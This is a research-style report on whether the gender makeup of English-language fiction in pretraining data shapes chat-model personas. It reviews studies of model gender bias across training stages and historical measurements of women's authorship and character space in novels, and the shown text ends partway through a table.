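# How the gender makeup of fiction in pretraining shapes model personas

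## How a chat model gets a persona, and what fiction might contribute

Large language models produce text by predicting it, which they learn to do from very large collections of human writing, including novels and short stories. A chat model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a language model that a company has trained further to answer people in a steady, recognisable manner. Researchers use the term "persona" for a character whose way of speaking and behaving the model produces consistently.

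*The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) traces a long decline in women's share of fiction titles from the 1850s. Men then wrote most English-language fiction during much of the twentieth century, and male characters get more space on the page than female ones. Whether any of these imbalances carry over into the personas of chat models is an open question. It is hard to study because a model changes a lot between training on novels and answering users, and most studies examine only one part of that process.

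### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages, and the first is pretraining. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, news article, forum thread or computer code, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the piece that actually came next a higher probability, repeating this across trillions of words. If "the surgeon took off" is followed by "his" three times as often as by "her" in the training text, a model that has learned to predict that text well will give "his" about three times the probability of "her", even if nobody intended it.

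Pretraining produces a base model, which Anthropic's *How AI gets its character* describes as a document completer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued from its opening. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, but David has been after the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. The story has no user or assistant. To continue it plausibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda wants, what David hides from her, and which character "she" and "he" refer to.

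When a user asks the finished chat version of the same model why humans crave sugar, it replies with an orderly explanation about scarce calories and dopamine. The reply also mentions "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as though a human were writing, but doesn't indicate whether the writer is a man or a woman. Marks and colleagues read slips like these as a sign that the assistant draws on human characters in the training text. They call this idea the persona selection model and do not regard it as a complete account.

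Post-training turns the base model, which completes documents, into an assistant. Companies keep many of the details private, so researchers often study OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the intermediate versions. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes the sequence for OLMo 3. The base model first learns to imitate good responses to instructions from about 2.1 million examples (supervised fine-tuning). It then trains on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, and becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

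Some developers also use a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's judgements and scores the chat model's replies. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), the large laboratories also train directly for personality traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness; Anthropic uses a method that relies on a written constitution, and OpenAI uses a list of desired behaviours called the Model Spec.

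### Three things that "persona" can mean

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that the meaning of "persona" in research on language models "stays vague", and proposes to reserve the word for the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, found that the term covers two separate literatures, one on the roles models play and one on profiles of their users. User profiles have little to do with fiction, but the remaining uses of the word still cover at least three different things.

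One kind of persona is the assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for another, as in the reply about sugar. This persona can shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the internal activity of the model Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its usual assistant pattern as it talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. A second kind is a character that the model writes or plays, such as Linda, David, or a pirate whom a user requests. A third is the set of default assumptions a model makes when the prompt leaves something open, such as the gender of an unnamed doctor. A default assumption is hardly a character, but much of the research on gender measures these assumptions because pronouns are easy to count.

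Findings about one of these may not hold for the others. A model could write equal numbers of men and women and still sound masculine to its users. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models also handle the cases differently internally. It breaks down the internal activity of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into thousands of "features", each a recurring pattern that tends to go with a recognisable concept or style. The study compared the model answering as itself, playing a role (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog) and writing a story. At the three depths examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. So a role seems to be the assistant with something added, while a character in a story has less in common with the assistant. The study used only emotional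 prompts and four roles, though its main findings held in a second model. If they hold generally, a count of the women in model-written stories is weak evidence about the assistant's own character.

### Five steps from novels to a persona

The hypothesis that fiction's imbalance reaches chat personas is really a chain of five claims.

1. Fiction is skewed by gender, in who wrote it or in whom it describes. The skew differs by period, so a good deal depends on which fiction one counts.
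2. The skewed fiction is in the training data. Developers do not take in a research library whole, and the stories they do collect may come from other decades and genres.
3. The model learns the skew. It could also learn it merely as a fact about novels, and reproduce it when it continues a novel and nowhere else.
4. The skew survives post-training, which uses different text and rewards different behaviour.
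5. The skew shows in a persona, in at least one of the three senses.

If any of these claims is false, the effect doesn't occur, however good the evidence for the others. There is fairly good evidence that models learn gender skews from text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the pretraining text of an early OLMo model for sentences that mention any of 220 occupations, and found that only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's writing followed this pattern closely and slightly exaggerated it. The result shows that a skew can pass from text to model, but because the pretraining text is a general collection, it doesn't show that novels supplied the skew.

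The evidence that pretraining's effects survive post-training is more indirect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) located patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, found that they form early in pretraining, and showed that patterns taken from a base model still steer the chat models built on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on favourable text about AI still affected models after identical post-training. Neither result concerns gender. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that the bias it calls deep stays near its pretrained level, while later training keeps adding a shallower kind, which raised the total measured bias from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.5% at the end.

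The last claim requires that characters in stories can influence the assistant, and they can, at least in the laboratory. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained finished chat models on thousands of short synthetic stories about humans. In one experiment, when characters were told not to do something, the helpful ones began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. Afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%, so it seems to pick up more from characters who resemble it.

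In another experiment, the characters were identical except for incidental objects, such as a sweatshirt or a cup, that linked them to an elite university or a less prestigious one. The assistant adopted the elite group's habits at a rate of 49.6%, compared with 21.7% for the other group's. This suggests that a character's gender might also matter, but the main experiments did not vary it. Their effects are also probably stronger than those of ordinary pretraining, because the stories came late in training and repeated a single conspicuous habit, whereas the gender imbalance in novels is spread thinly across many books that appear early in training.

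### Other explanations for the same result

If a chat model does treat an unnamed engineer as a man, fiction is one possible cause, and the most obvious others are nonfiction and ordinary web text. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) measured how similar the contexts of different words were in over 630 billion words from web pages. Words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", were closer in use to words for men than to words for women, a medium-sized difference by the usual standards (0.465 standard deviations). A model could learn this masculine default, the habit of treating a person of unstated gender as male, without training on any novels. The web pages probably include some fiction, though, so researchers would have to change only the fiction in a training set to isolate its effect.

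Post-training may also add a skew or reverse one already in the base model. In the study by Thaler and colleagues, the base model under-represented women in most occupations and the final chat version over-represented them. Gadhia and colleagues asked the OLMo 3 base model, and the model from each of three post-training stages, for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The odds ratios they report mean that for an occupation where the base model wrote one woman for every man, the fine-tuned model would write 2.31 women for every man, the model from the next stage 2.77 and the final model 3.14.

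These figures need some care because the base model, which cannot follow instructions, received a differently worded prompt, and the margins of error for the three later stages overlap a great deal. The overall shift towards women is much clearer than the steady climb. The ranking of roles from most female to most male changed little, with secretaries and nurses staying at one end and mechanics and carpenters at the other. A skew from pretraining can therefore persist in the ranking of jobs while the total number of women moves in the opposite direction.

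Before any post-training, the OLMo 3 base model wrote women into nearly all of 84 candidate occupations more often than US labour statistics would predict. This complicates the fiction hypothesis, because male-dominated novels would not obviously lead to that result.

It is also unclear where the later shift comes from. Thaler and colleagues point to post-training data that is more balanced than the pretraining text, though the fine-tuning examples are still 61% male. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a similar cause in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and did not find one. Female words outnumber male ones there by only 7.7%, and mentions of the chosen occupations lean male. *GenderBench* (2025), a collection of tests for gender bias, also found signs that models favor women. It notes that this is unexpected, since men write a disproportionate share of online text, and leaves open which stage of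 training is responsible. Reward models do not offer a simple explanation either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on pronouns and occupations, and found that six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no measurable lean. Post-training may well affect gender differently in different models.

Finally, readers may assign a gender to the model themselves, based on a chatty phrase or an interest in sport. In the experiment in *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), readers rated even models instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine as slightly masculine.

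### "Male" and "female" as coded categories

Almost all of this research sorts people into male and female. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as binary. The reasons are mostly practical. Gadhia and colleagues compare their narratives with US labour statistics, which report only two categories, and Thaler and colleagues use lists of unmistakably gendered words. Underwood and colleagues also have a historical reason. They coded authors and characters as feminine, masculine, or other and unknown because most public representation of gender in the period they study worked that way, and they say they are studying conventional roles, not personal identity.

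Gender coding misses characters whose gender the text does not mark. Underwood and colleagues' software identifies gender from names and titles such as "Miss", so it passes over characters known only as "the footman". It also passes over first-person narrators, because "I" has no gender in English. The counts of fiction therefore leave out the characters who speak most like a chat assistant, which also says "I". Studies of model-written text have a similar gap. Thaler and colleagues discarded responses with mixed or no gendered words, and Gadhia and colleagues dropped narratives without a recognisable gender from their calculation of the odds. A model that learned to avoid gender would mostly be excluded from these results, although a researcher might want to count it as neutral.

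Another reason nonbinary people are missing is that they appear so rarely in text that models learn unstable representations of the words for them, as *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) points out. Hafner and colleagues tested 16 models and found that some linked sex characteristics more strongly with random nouns for non-human things than with words like "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". Results about men and women can't be assumed to apply to nonbinary people.

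The two categories are also less solid than they look in the numbers. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, objects to computational studies that treat "male" and "female" as transparent facts about how people write. In one of her examples, a scholar tried to sort novels by their authors' gender, using a list of telltale words from an earlier study. The list failed, even though the two collections shared some authors, and he had to make a new one from the novels in his own collection. A measure of "feminine" writing from one set of novels may not mean much for another set, or for the output of a chat model.

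## Who wrote English-language fiction, and how much of it describes women

Fiction can have a gender skew because women wrote fewer of the books or because the books contain less about women. Author share, the usual measure of the first, is the proportion of works of fiction in a collection that women wrote. Character space, the measure of the second, is the proportion of all words describing male or female characters that describe female ones. The two measures tend to rise and fall together because women write about women more than men do, but neither is a good substitute for the other. Every novel a model trains on contains the descriptions that character space measures, but the author's name may appear only on the title page.

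### Counting characters in 104,000 books

Most of the long-run evidence on who wrote English-language fiction and how much of it describes women comes from the study by Underwood and colleagues. It covers 104,000 works of fiction, nearly all from 1780 to 2007. Most come from HathiTrust, a digital library that draws mainly on American university libraries. The researchers identified characters using BookNLP, a program that Bamman developed for analysing fiction.

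BookNLP groups the names in a book that refer to the same person, so that "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet" count as one character. It then uses the grammar of each sentence to link each character to words such as the verbs they are the subject of, the adjectives that describe them, and the things they possess, including abstract ones like "her spirits". It infers each character's gender mostly from their name and title. Character space is the percentage of these words linked to women, leaving out characters of unknown gender, so a novel with 600 such words about men and 400 about women has a character space of 40%. Underwood and colleagues also excluded dialogue, though including it would not have changed the trend much.

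BookNLP may split Pip, in *Great Expectations*, into two characters because his full name is Philip Pirrip, and "Miss Bennet" can mean different people at different points in a novel. Mistakes like these distort a count of characters more than a count of words, since each fragment usually keeps the right gender. When BookNLP labels a character a woman, it is right 94.7% of the time (its precision), and it finds 83.1% of the women (its recall). For men the figures are 91.3% and 85.7%. If words are misassigned at the same rates as characters, a true share of 40% of character space for women would be measured as about 38%, a small error compared with the historical changes. The researchers also compared the program's labels with human judgements for 525 characters spread over the whole period. Accuracy differed from its usual level only in the eighteenth century.

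The gender labels for authors come from matching first names against historical US census records. *Gender and Literary Geography* (Evans and Wilkens, 2025) reused these labels for 21,347 books published in Britain between 1800 and 2009, and gives more detail on how well the method works. It assigns a gender only when a name belongs to that gender more than 80% of the time, so an author called Evelyn or Sidney is labelled unknown. The best-known pseudonyms, such as George Eliot, needed correcting by hand. The labels were correct for 91% of the authors labelled as women and 99% of those labelled as men.

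About 16% of the British books had an author of unknown gender. Biographical research identified the gender of some of these authors, and 78% of those identified were men, so leaving these books out slightly overstates women's share. That share is about 36% without them and would be about 33% with them, if the identified authors are typical of the rest.

### Women's share of authorship

Women wrote roughly half of the HathiTrust fiction titles from 1850 and roughly a quarter of those from 1950. Their share began to recover around 1970. Scholars had noticed parts of this decline in the periods they studied, but Underwood and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had suggested it lasted from 1800 to 1960.

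The fall could in principle reflect which books university librarians chose to buy. To check, the researchers sampled by hand four years of *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine that has recorded books published in America since 1873. They judged each author's gender themselves, so the results didn't depend on the census method. Only 56% of the works in this sample were in HathiTrust. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, but the fall was, if anything, steeper than in the libraries.

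They also looked at the magazine's lists of the year's bestselling novels, in case the decline affected only books that few people read. Women's share fell there too between the first half of the twentieth century and 1950 to 1970, although the pattern was a little different. The library data also show a sharp drop at 1923, which looks suspicious because copyright begins to restrict what libraries can digitise at that point. The drop may have nothing to do with who was writing.

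*NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, by Underwood, Kimutis and Witte, provides a second check, using a larger HathiTrust collection of 210,305 volumes. Three readers examined samples by hand, and pairs of them agreed about an author's gender 95% of the time. The same decline appeared in both American and British fiction, but here women's share peaked in the late nineteenth century and fully recovered only in the twenty-first. The decline is therefore much better established than its starting date.

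The share of fiction written by women depends somewhat on which books are counted. When Underwood, Kimutis and Witte gave more weight to books that exist in many copies, women's share was slightly lower for 1870 to 1950. This suggests that men's books were a little more likely to be reprinted and bought by libraries, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The share can be quite different in a hand-picked collection. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026) uses 150 canonical British and American novels from 1771 to 1930, and women wrote 69 of them, or 46%.

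HathiTrust also has large gaps. It holds a little more than half of the nineteenth-century fiction that *Publishers Weekly* mentions, and less than a quarter of the twentieth-century fiction. Pulp magazines are mostly missing, and Underwood, Kimutis and Witte removed most fiction for young children. They expect that the recovery in women's share of authorship since 1970 would look much steeper with children's books included, because women write a large part of them.

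### Why women's share fell

The best-known account is *Edging Women Out*, Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin's study of Victorian novelists and their publishers. In Underwood and colleagues' summary, women dominated the novel early in the nineteenth century because writing novels was not yet a high-status career. After about 1840 it brought more prestige and better working conditions, and men entered the field. Tuchman and Fortin also argue that reviewers and publishers' contracts put women at a growing disadvantage. They acknowledge a more cheerful possibility, that women had begun to find intellectual work elsewhere.

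Ellen Miller Casey disagreed after studying late-nineteenth-century reviews in one periodical, *The Athenaeum*, and finding little sign that men were steadily pushing women out. The library counts go against Casey on the overall trend, but they can't settle the argument about reviewing, because women's share of titles would fall in the same way whether hostile reviewers drove women out of fiction or better opportunities drew them away.

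While women's share of fiction was falling, their share of nonfiction in HathiTrust grew enormously, apart from a pause in the mid-twentieth century. This fits the idea that women had more options. Underwood and colleagues find both the rising status of the novel and the opening of other careers very plausible explanations for the decline up to about 1940. After that, women's shares of fiction and nonfiction fell and then rose together, so the cause was probably broader, such as general attitudes to women and work.

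### How much room female characters get

*The Gender Balance of Fiction, 1800-2007*, a blog post by Underwood and Bamman, reports that female characters generally had 40% or more of the character space in the nineteenth century and about 30% by the 1950s and 1960s. From the 1970s their share rose almost to its nineteenth-century level. The post comes from an earlier stage of the project that used 93,708 volumes. Counting the characters or measuring their dialogue showed the same decline to differing degrees, as did a separate University of Chicago collection, which concentrates on fairly prominent American novels and leaves out translations.

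Underwood and colleagues write in the abstract of the finished article that between 1850 and 1950 women "lose almost half the space they had occupied in fiction". That is about right for women's share of authors, but it can give an exaggerated idea of the decline in their share of character space, which fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%.

Individual books also vary widely around an average of 30% or 40%. Evans and Wilkens, who count dialogue as part of character space, found that men get about twice as much character space as women in their British collection. Women had less than a quarter of the space in 8,528 of the books and more than three-quarters in only 746. Their share is 37% in *Middlemarch*, which many readers remember as the story of Dorothea Brooke, because the men around her take up so much of the book. Their share in *Mrs Dalloway* is 53%, which is roughly the threshold for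 the most female-centred fifth of the collection.

*The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) examines what characters do to each other in 87,531 works from the HathiTrust data, two-thirds of them by men. In the average book, 38.9% of the actions between recurring characters are by men toward other men, and 11.4% are by women toward other women. The remaining half are between a man and a woman.

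Most of the difference in those numbers follows from there being fewer women, rather than from novelists deliberately keeping women apart. Counting both the character who acts and the character acted on, women fill about 36% of the places. If authors had paired characters at random in those proportions, about 13% of the actions would have been between two women, slightly more than the 11.4% that Stuhler found.

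In books by men, female characters get on average only a quarter to a third of the character space, while in books by women the division is much closer to equal. Underwood and colleagues found that this gap was stable across two hundred years. In an interview for *Women laugh, men chuckle, and other differences uncovered by algorithms* (Heckel, 2018), Underwood said that women represent the world as it is "and men just don't". This somewhat overstates the balance in women's books, which also gave slightly less room to female characters as the decades went by. Men's growing share of the profession therefore cannot fully explain the decline in space given to female characters.

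No one knows why both men and women wrote less about women. Underwood and colleagues suggest that modernist writers favoured a more masculine kind of literature, or that adventure stories, detective stories and Westerns took over from domestic fiction. Underwood and Bamman had looked for an effect of the adventure genres but found no clear evidence, partly because the boundaries between genres are blurred. The language used to describe men and women grew more alike over the same period, so the decline did not come with a sharper separation of male and female roles.

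### What a change of authors can and can't do

Some simple arithmetic shows how far the gender of authors can account for the shortage of female characters. Call women's author share *w*, the character space in women's books *a*, and the character space in men's books *b*. The figure for the whole collection is a weighted average:

character space = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

This treats every book as having the same number of words about characters. If women's novels were longer than men's, *w* would have to be women's share of those words rather than their share of titles.

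Suppose that female characters get 45% of the space in women's books and 30% in men's, roughly in line with the measured gap. If women write half the books, female characters get 37.5% of the space overall (0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.30). If women write only a quarter, the figure is about 34% (0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.30). Halving women's share of authorship therefore lowers female characters' share of the space by less than four percentage points.

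The effect is small because the total always lies between *b* and *a*. Even going from no women authors to only women authors would raise it by just 15 points, from 30% to 45%. The table gives other combinations.

| Women's share of titles | Character space in women's books | Character space in men's books | Character space overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 45% | 30% | 33.75% |
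| 25% | 45% | 35% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 100% | 45% | – | 45% |

In the third row, women write a quarter of the books, but men give their female characters 35% of the space instead of 30%. This five-point increase raises the overall share of space given to female characters exactly as much as doubling women's share of authorship. At least when men write most of the books, how they write affects that overall share more than how many of the authors are men.

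With these values, the change in authorship explains a little over a third of the actual decline, from about 40% to about 30%. The rest must come from changes within men's and women's books. For instance, if *a* fell from 47% to 42% and *b* from 33% to 26% while women's share of authors halved, the total would fall from 40% to 30%. Underwood and Bamman call the declines within each group slight, but falls of five and seven points are perhaps too large to be called slight. The true gap between men's and women's books may therefore have been wider than 15 points, in which case authorship would explain more of the decline.

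Selecting novels by their contents would probably give a better gender balance of characters than selecting them by the author's gender. An author's gender could still affect a language model in other ways, such as through style, which character space does not measure.

### Books since 2000

Women write a much larger share of books than they did when the imbalance was greatest. *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (Waldfogel, 2023) uses authors' first names to estimate women's share of all books, fiction and nonfiction together. In the Library of Congress's holdings, that share was 10% for the nineteenth century, 18% by 1960 and nearly 40% by 2010. Among new US copyright registrations, it passed 50% a few years later. The published version, *The Welfare Effects of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (2025), confirms that women now publish more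 than half of new books.

For the nineteenth century, these figures are much lower than those for fiction because they include history, science, law and everything else that men then wrote almost alone. For the same reason, they can't show exactly what share of new novels women write. Waldfogel found that women's share rose quickly after 1970 in every genre, not just romance. Women may write far more of the most popular fiction than men do. The Bookseller's *Are men being pushed out of publishing?* reports that women wrote 17 of the 20 bestselling novels in Britain, although Freida McFadden alone wrote five of them.

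Even when women write most of the books in a collection, most of the characters may not be female. With the same illustrative values as before, if women wrote 55% of the books, female characters would get only 38% of the character space. Contemporary women may also write about men more than the historical data suggest. Eve Kraicer and Andrew Piper of McGill University analysed 1,330 novels from 2001 to 2015, including bestsellers, prize winners, romances, mysteries and science fiction. They found nearly two male characters for every female one, and the author's gender had little effect on the ratio, according to the McGill Reporter's *Creative writing not so creative when it comes to women*.

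That result is hard to reconcile with a gap between men's and women's books that had lasted for two centuries. If *a* and *b* had become equal, the number of novelists who were women would make no difference to the total. But Kraicer and Piper counted characters, while the earlier studies mainly counted words. A woman and a man might each write a novel with ten male and five female characters, and the woman might spend far more of her pages on the female characters. The main characters in the McGill novels were split almost equally between men and women, so much of the imbalance must be among the supporting characters. The two studies also chose their books differently, since most of the McGill novels were in some way prominent and university libraries hold many obscure ones.

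The difference between protagonists and other characters also matters in children's books. *Are there too few boy protagonists?* (Bransford, 2026) cites figures from an article by Sophia Nguyen in *The Atlantic*. In this year's novels for readers aged 8 to 12, girl protagonists outnumber boys by two to one, and in realistic stories by three to one. The skew has reversed, at least for leading roles, but the figures don't show how many supporting characters are male.

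Publishers have sometimes had a commercial argument for male leads. If men won't read about women but women will read about anyone, a book about a man has more potential buyers. Bologna, Lundberg and Wilkens (2025) tested this premise with almost 3,000 Americans in *Causal Effect of Character Gender on Readers’ Preferences*. Each participant read the openings of two stories, one about a hiker called Sam and the other about Alex, who goes to a café to draw. One character, picked at random, was "she" and the other was "he". Participants then chose which story they would keep reading.

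Men showed no sign of avoiding a female lead. They chose the hike story 76% of the time when Sam was a woman and 75% when Sam was a man, a difference that could easily be chance. Women chose it 77% of the time when Sam was a woman and 70% when Sam was a man. The experiment used only one pair of stories, with names that suit either gender, and it is weak evidence about readers in 1950. Publishers may also have acted for decades on the belief that men avoid female leads, even if it was false.

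### The narrators nobody counted

Underwood and colleagues and Evans and Wilkens all left out first-person narrators whose gender BookNLP cannot identify, which is a large omission from all of the character space figures. In *Jane Eyre*, for example, nearly everything Jane does and feels as "I" goes uncounted, while Mr Rochester's actions count towards the male total. In *David Copperfield*, the omission lowers the male total instead, because the narrator is a man.

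*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* covers 150 canonical novels, of which 43 (29%) have a first-person narrator. The collection stops in 1930 and is far from a random sample, so this share is only a rough guide to how common such novels are. The narrator is usually also the most fully described person in the story.

As a rough calculation, suppose that narrators account for a tenth of all the words about characters, and that women's measured share of the rest is 37.5%. Women's true share would then be about 34% if every narrator were a man and about 44% if every narrator were a woman. That 10-point gap is more than twice the effect of halving women's share of authorship.

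First-person narrators are the most serious omission for a study of chat assistants, which also say "I". If a model picks up a way of talking about itself from fiction, narrators are a more obvious source than the third-person characters that BookNLP can find. Most novelists may choose a narrator of their own gender. If so, the gender split among authors would affect narrators much more than it affects third-person characters, and the decades when men wrote three-quarters of the novels would have left mostly male narrators. None of these studies tests this, and Underwood and colleagues leave it to later research to find out whether the history of narrators differs from that of other characters.

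## How novels describe male and female characters

Character space measures how much of a novel describes women, but a novelist could give a man and a woman equal space and still describe them differently, for example by writing mostly about her tears and his property. Underwood and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a character's gender from the words describing them, to test how strongly these descriptions differed. The model's predictions became less accurate after the middle of the nineteenth century, as novelists came to describe men and women in more similar words.

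### Guessing gender from 54 words

The test used 84,000 characters from novels in HathiTrust. For each character, the researchers kept an unordered list of the words that BookNLP had linked to it. They removed names and words that state a gender almost by definition, such as "girlhood" and "husband", but kept words for body parts and clothes, such as "moustache" and "skirt". They also kept the typical character's list to about 54 words in every decade, since longer descriptions would have made gender easier to guess.

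For each decade they drew 800 men and 800 women at random and kept the 2,200 most common words in the sample. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two groups. It gives every word a weight, which here is positive if the word tends to go with women and negative if it tends to go with men. To classify a character, the model adds up the weights of the character's words and turns the total, *t*, into a probability that the character is a woman:

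probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

If "tears" had a weight of +1.2 and "pocket" a weight of −0.7 (both numbers are invented), a character with one of each would have a total of 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of being a woman. The model learns its weights from some of the characters and then predicts the gender of others, so it can't succeed by memorising examples. The researchers ran fifteen of these models per decade.

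The model's accuracy peaked at about 76% in the mid-nineteenth century and fell to about 66% by the 2000s. Each sample was half men and half women, so random guessing would score 50%, and the shortage of female characters can't explain the decline. The model's advantage over guessing shrank by nearly two-fifths, from about 26 points to 16. The trend before 1850 is unclear and depends on which words the researchers exclude, but the later decline persisted when they changed the word lists, the source of the novels and the model's settings.

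The 76% accuracy is hard to judge on its own. Models that predict a book's genre often exceed 90%, but they use the whole volume. For a fairer comparison, Underwood and colleagues used the same short character descriptions to predict the author's gender. They first removed some of the male characters from men's books so that the model could not rely on men's tendency to write about men. The median accuracy was 57.4%. A few dozen words about a character therefore reveal a good deal about the character's gender but very little about the author's. A language model trains on entire books and could pick up fainter traces of the author, but character descriptions contain few of them.

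Books by women distinguish less sharply between male and female characters than books by men do. Guesses about a character's gender were 2.5% less accurate on average for books by women. Men's growing share of authorship should therefore have made characters' genders easier to guess, but they became harder to guess anyway. Underwood and colleagues suggest that a man writing a Western or a detective story may include only one woman and make her conspicuously "The Woman", though they did not test this.

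### The words that carried the difference

The researchers measured how much more often each word appeared per 10,000 words about women than per 10,000 words about men. In the nineteenth century, many of the words that distinguished women from men concerned thought and feeling. Novelists used "felt", "heart", "tears" and "sighs" more for women, along with less emotional terms such as "mind" and "spirits". One of the few inner states they attributed more often to men was "passion", which was sometimes a euphemism for lust. This pattern fits the literary scholar Nancy Armstrong's argument that the early novel treated inner life as a female domain. The pattern faded over the following century, and for a short time in the 1960s novelists used "felt" more often for men.

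The counts can't show whether men in fiction began to feel more or everyone began to feel less. Stuhler's study of how characters act on each other provides some evidence for the second. Verbs such as "love", "hate" and "miss" became much rarer between men and women after the nineteenth century. The fall was steeper for female characters, so male characters had the larger share of these verbs from the 1940s onwards, even though the verbs had become rarer for them too.

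Descriptions of men's and women's space in the home converge in a similar way. In early nineteenth-century novels, men have houses and countries, while women have chambers and apartments inside the houses. By the late twentieth century, the house belongs slightly more often to women. Underwood and colleagues mention two possible reasons: married women gained legal ownership of property, and people came to see the whole suburban home as private, domestic space.

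Other differences first appeared in the twentieth century. In mid-century novels, especially those from around the Second World War, women smile and laugh, while men grin and chuckle. Raymond Chandler's detectives, for instance, grin constantly and without much warmth. "Smile" and "laugh" seem to have become associated with women first, perhaps leading writers to choose other words for men.

The Mary Sue's *Men Grin and Women Scream* reports an independent count by Ben Blatt of verbs in 300 books, including twentieth-century classics, recent bestsellers and recent prize winners. "Grinned" and "chuckled" were among the five verbs most associated with men, and "wept" and "murmured" were among the five most associated with women. Underwood and colleagues think this habit is dying out in fiction, but readers may still recognise it. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and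 colleagues, 2026) analyses ratings of 2,000 characters, mostly from film and television. Characters rated as "masculine" tended to be rated as "chortling", and those rated as "feminine" as "giggling".

Physical description became more important and more gendered, even as the overall difference between descriptions of men and women shrank. In the late nineteenth century, eyes, lips, face and voice were associated with women. In recent fiction, hair is one of the strongest signs that a character is a woman, while chests and especially pockets came to be associated with men, who often put things in their pockets.

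In *Enumerating Gendered Bodies In Two Centuries of English-Language Fiction*, Cheng repeated the guessing test using only descriptions of bodies, in about 15,000 novels. Accuracy rose from about 76% to about 83% by the 1970s, then fell to about 77% by the 2000s. So for more than a century, novelists described men's and women's bodies in increasingly different ways, while describing their minds and rooms in increasingly similar ways. A single measure of how gendered fiction was at a given date would hide both trends.

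The choice of words to study may also explain an apparent disagreement about the nineteenth century. In *Understanding Gender and Character Agency in the 19th Century Novel*, Jockers and Kirilloff (2016) used grammar-analysis software to collect pairs such as "he said" and "she walked", then trained a model to predict the pronoun from the verb. They found that the relationship between gender and verbs changed little over the century. Underwood and colleagues accept that this may be right, because most of the change they measured came in the twentieth century.

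In *From a distance 'You might mistake her for a man'*, Kirilloff, Capuano and colleagues (2018) closely read three of the novels that broke the pattern, including *Jane Eyre*. The characters do behave unconventionally for their time. But how far the novelists openly questioned the period's norms varied, and depended on narration and other aspects of character that verbs don't capture, so a novelist who gave a heroine "masculine" verbs wasn't necessarily protesting against those norms.

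Interpretations of such lists can also be circular. Mandell criticises an earlier book in which Jockers found "heart" and "love" more often in women's novels and called this consistent with "our stereotypes" of feminine prose. The novels spanned two hundred years, and Mandell objects that their stereotypes may not match ours. The word "heart" lost much of its connection with female characters during that time, which supports the objection. Mandell exempts Underwood and Bamman's work from this criticism, which treats gender as something that changes.

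### Who acts, and whose looks matter

In *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether novels present women as people who do things or as people to look at, which words like "smile" and "pocket" don't show. They studied 79 novels chosen from the most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most date from 1840 to 1940, and some are translations.

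Their first measure, agency bias, compares how often male and female characters perform actions. In "Bob was seen by Alice", Alice is the agent even though Bob is the grammatical subject. The researchers calculated the share of mentions in which male characters are agents, divided it by the same share for female characters, and subtracted one. If men are agents in 60% of their mentions and women in 50%, the score is 0.2. Zero means no difference, and a negative score means that women are agents in a larger share of their mentions.

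The second measure, appearance bias, uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers began with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news articles and trained them further on a single novel. They then checked whether words for women had moved closer to about 1,000 appearance words, such as "complexion", "dress" and "ugly", than words for men had. A positive score can arise without extra attention to women. *Lady Audley's Secret*, by Mary Elizabeth Braddon, has a high score of 1.575 because the words for men moved away from the appearance words while those for women stayed close.

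| Novels | Number | Agency bias | Appearance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.067* | 0.176* |
| By men | 54 | 0.090* | 0.164* |
| By women | 23 | 0.014 | 0.185 |
| Male first-person narrator | 22 | 0.144* | 0.186* |
| Female first-person narrator | 9 | 0.095 | 0.069 |

*An asterisk marks an average that differs from zero by more than chance would easily explain.*

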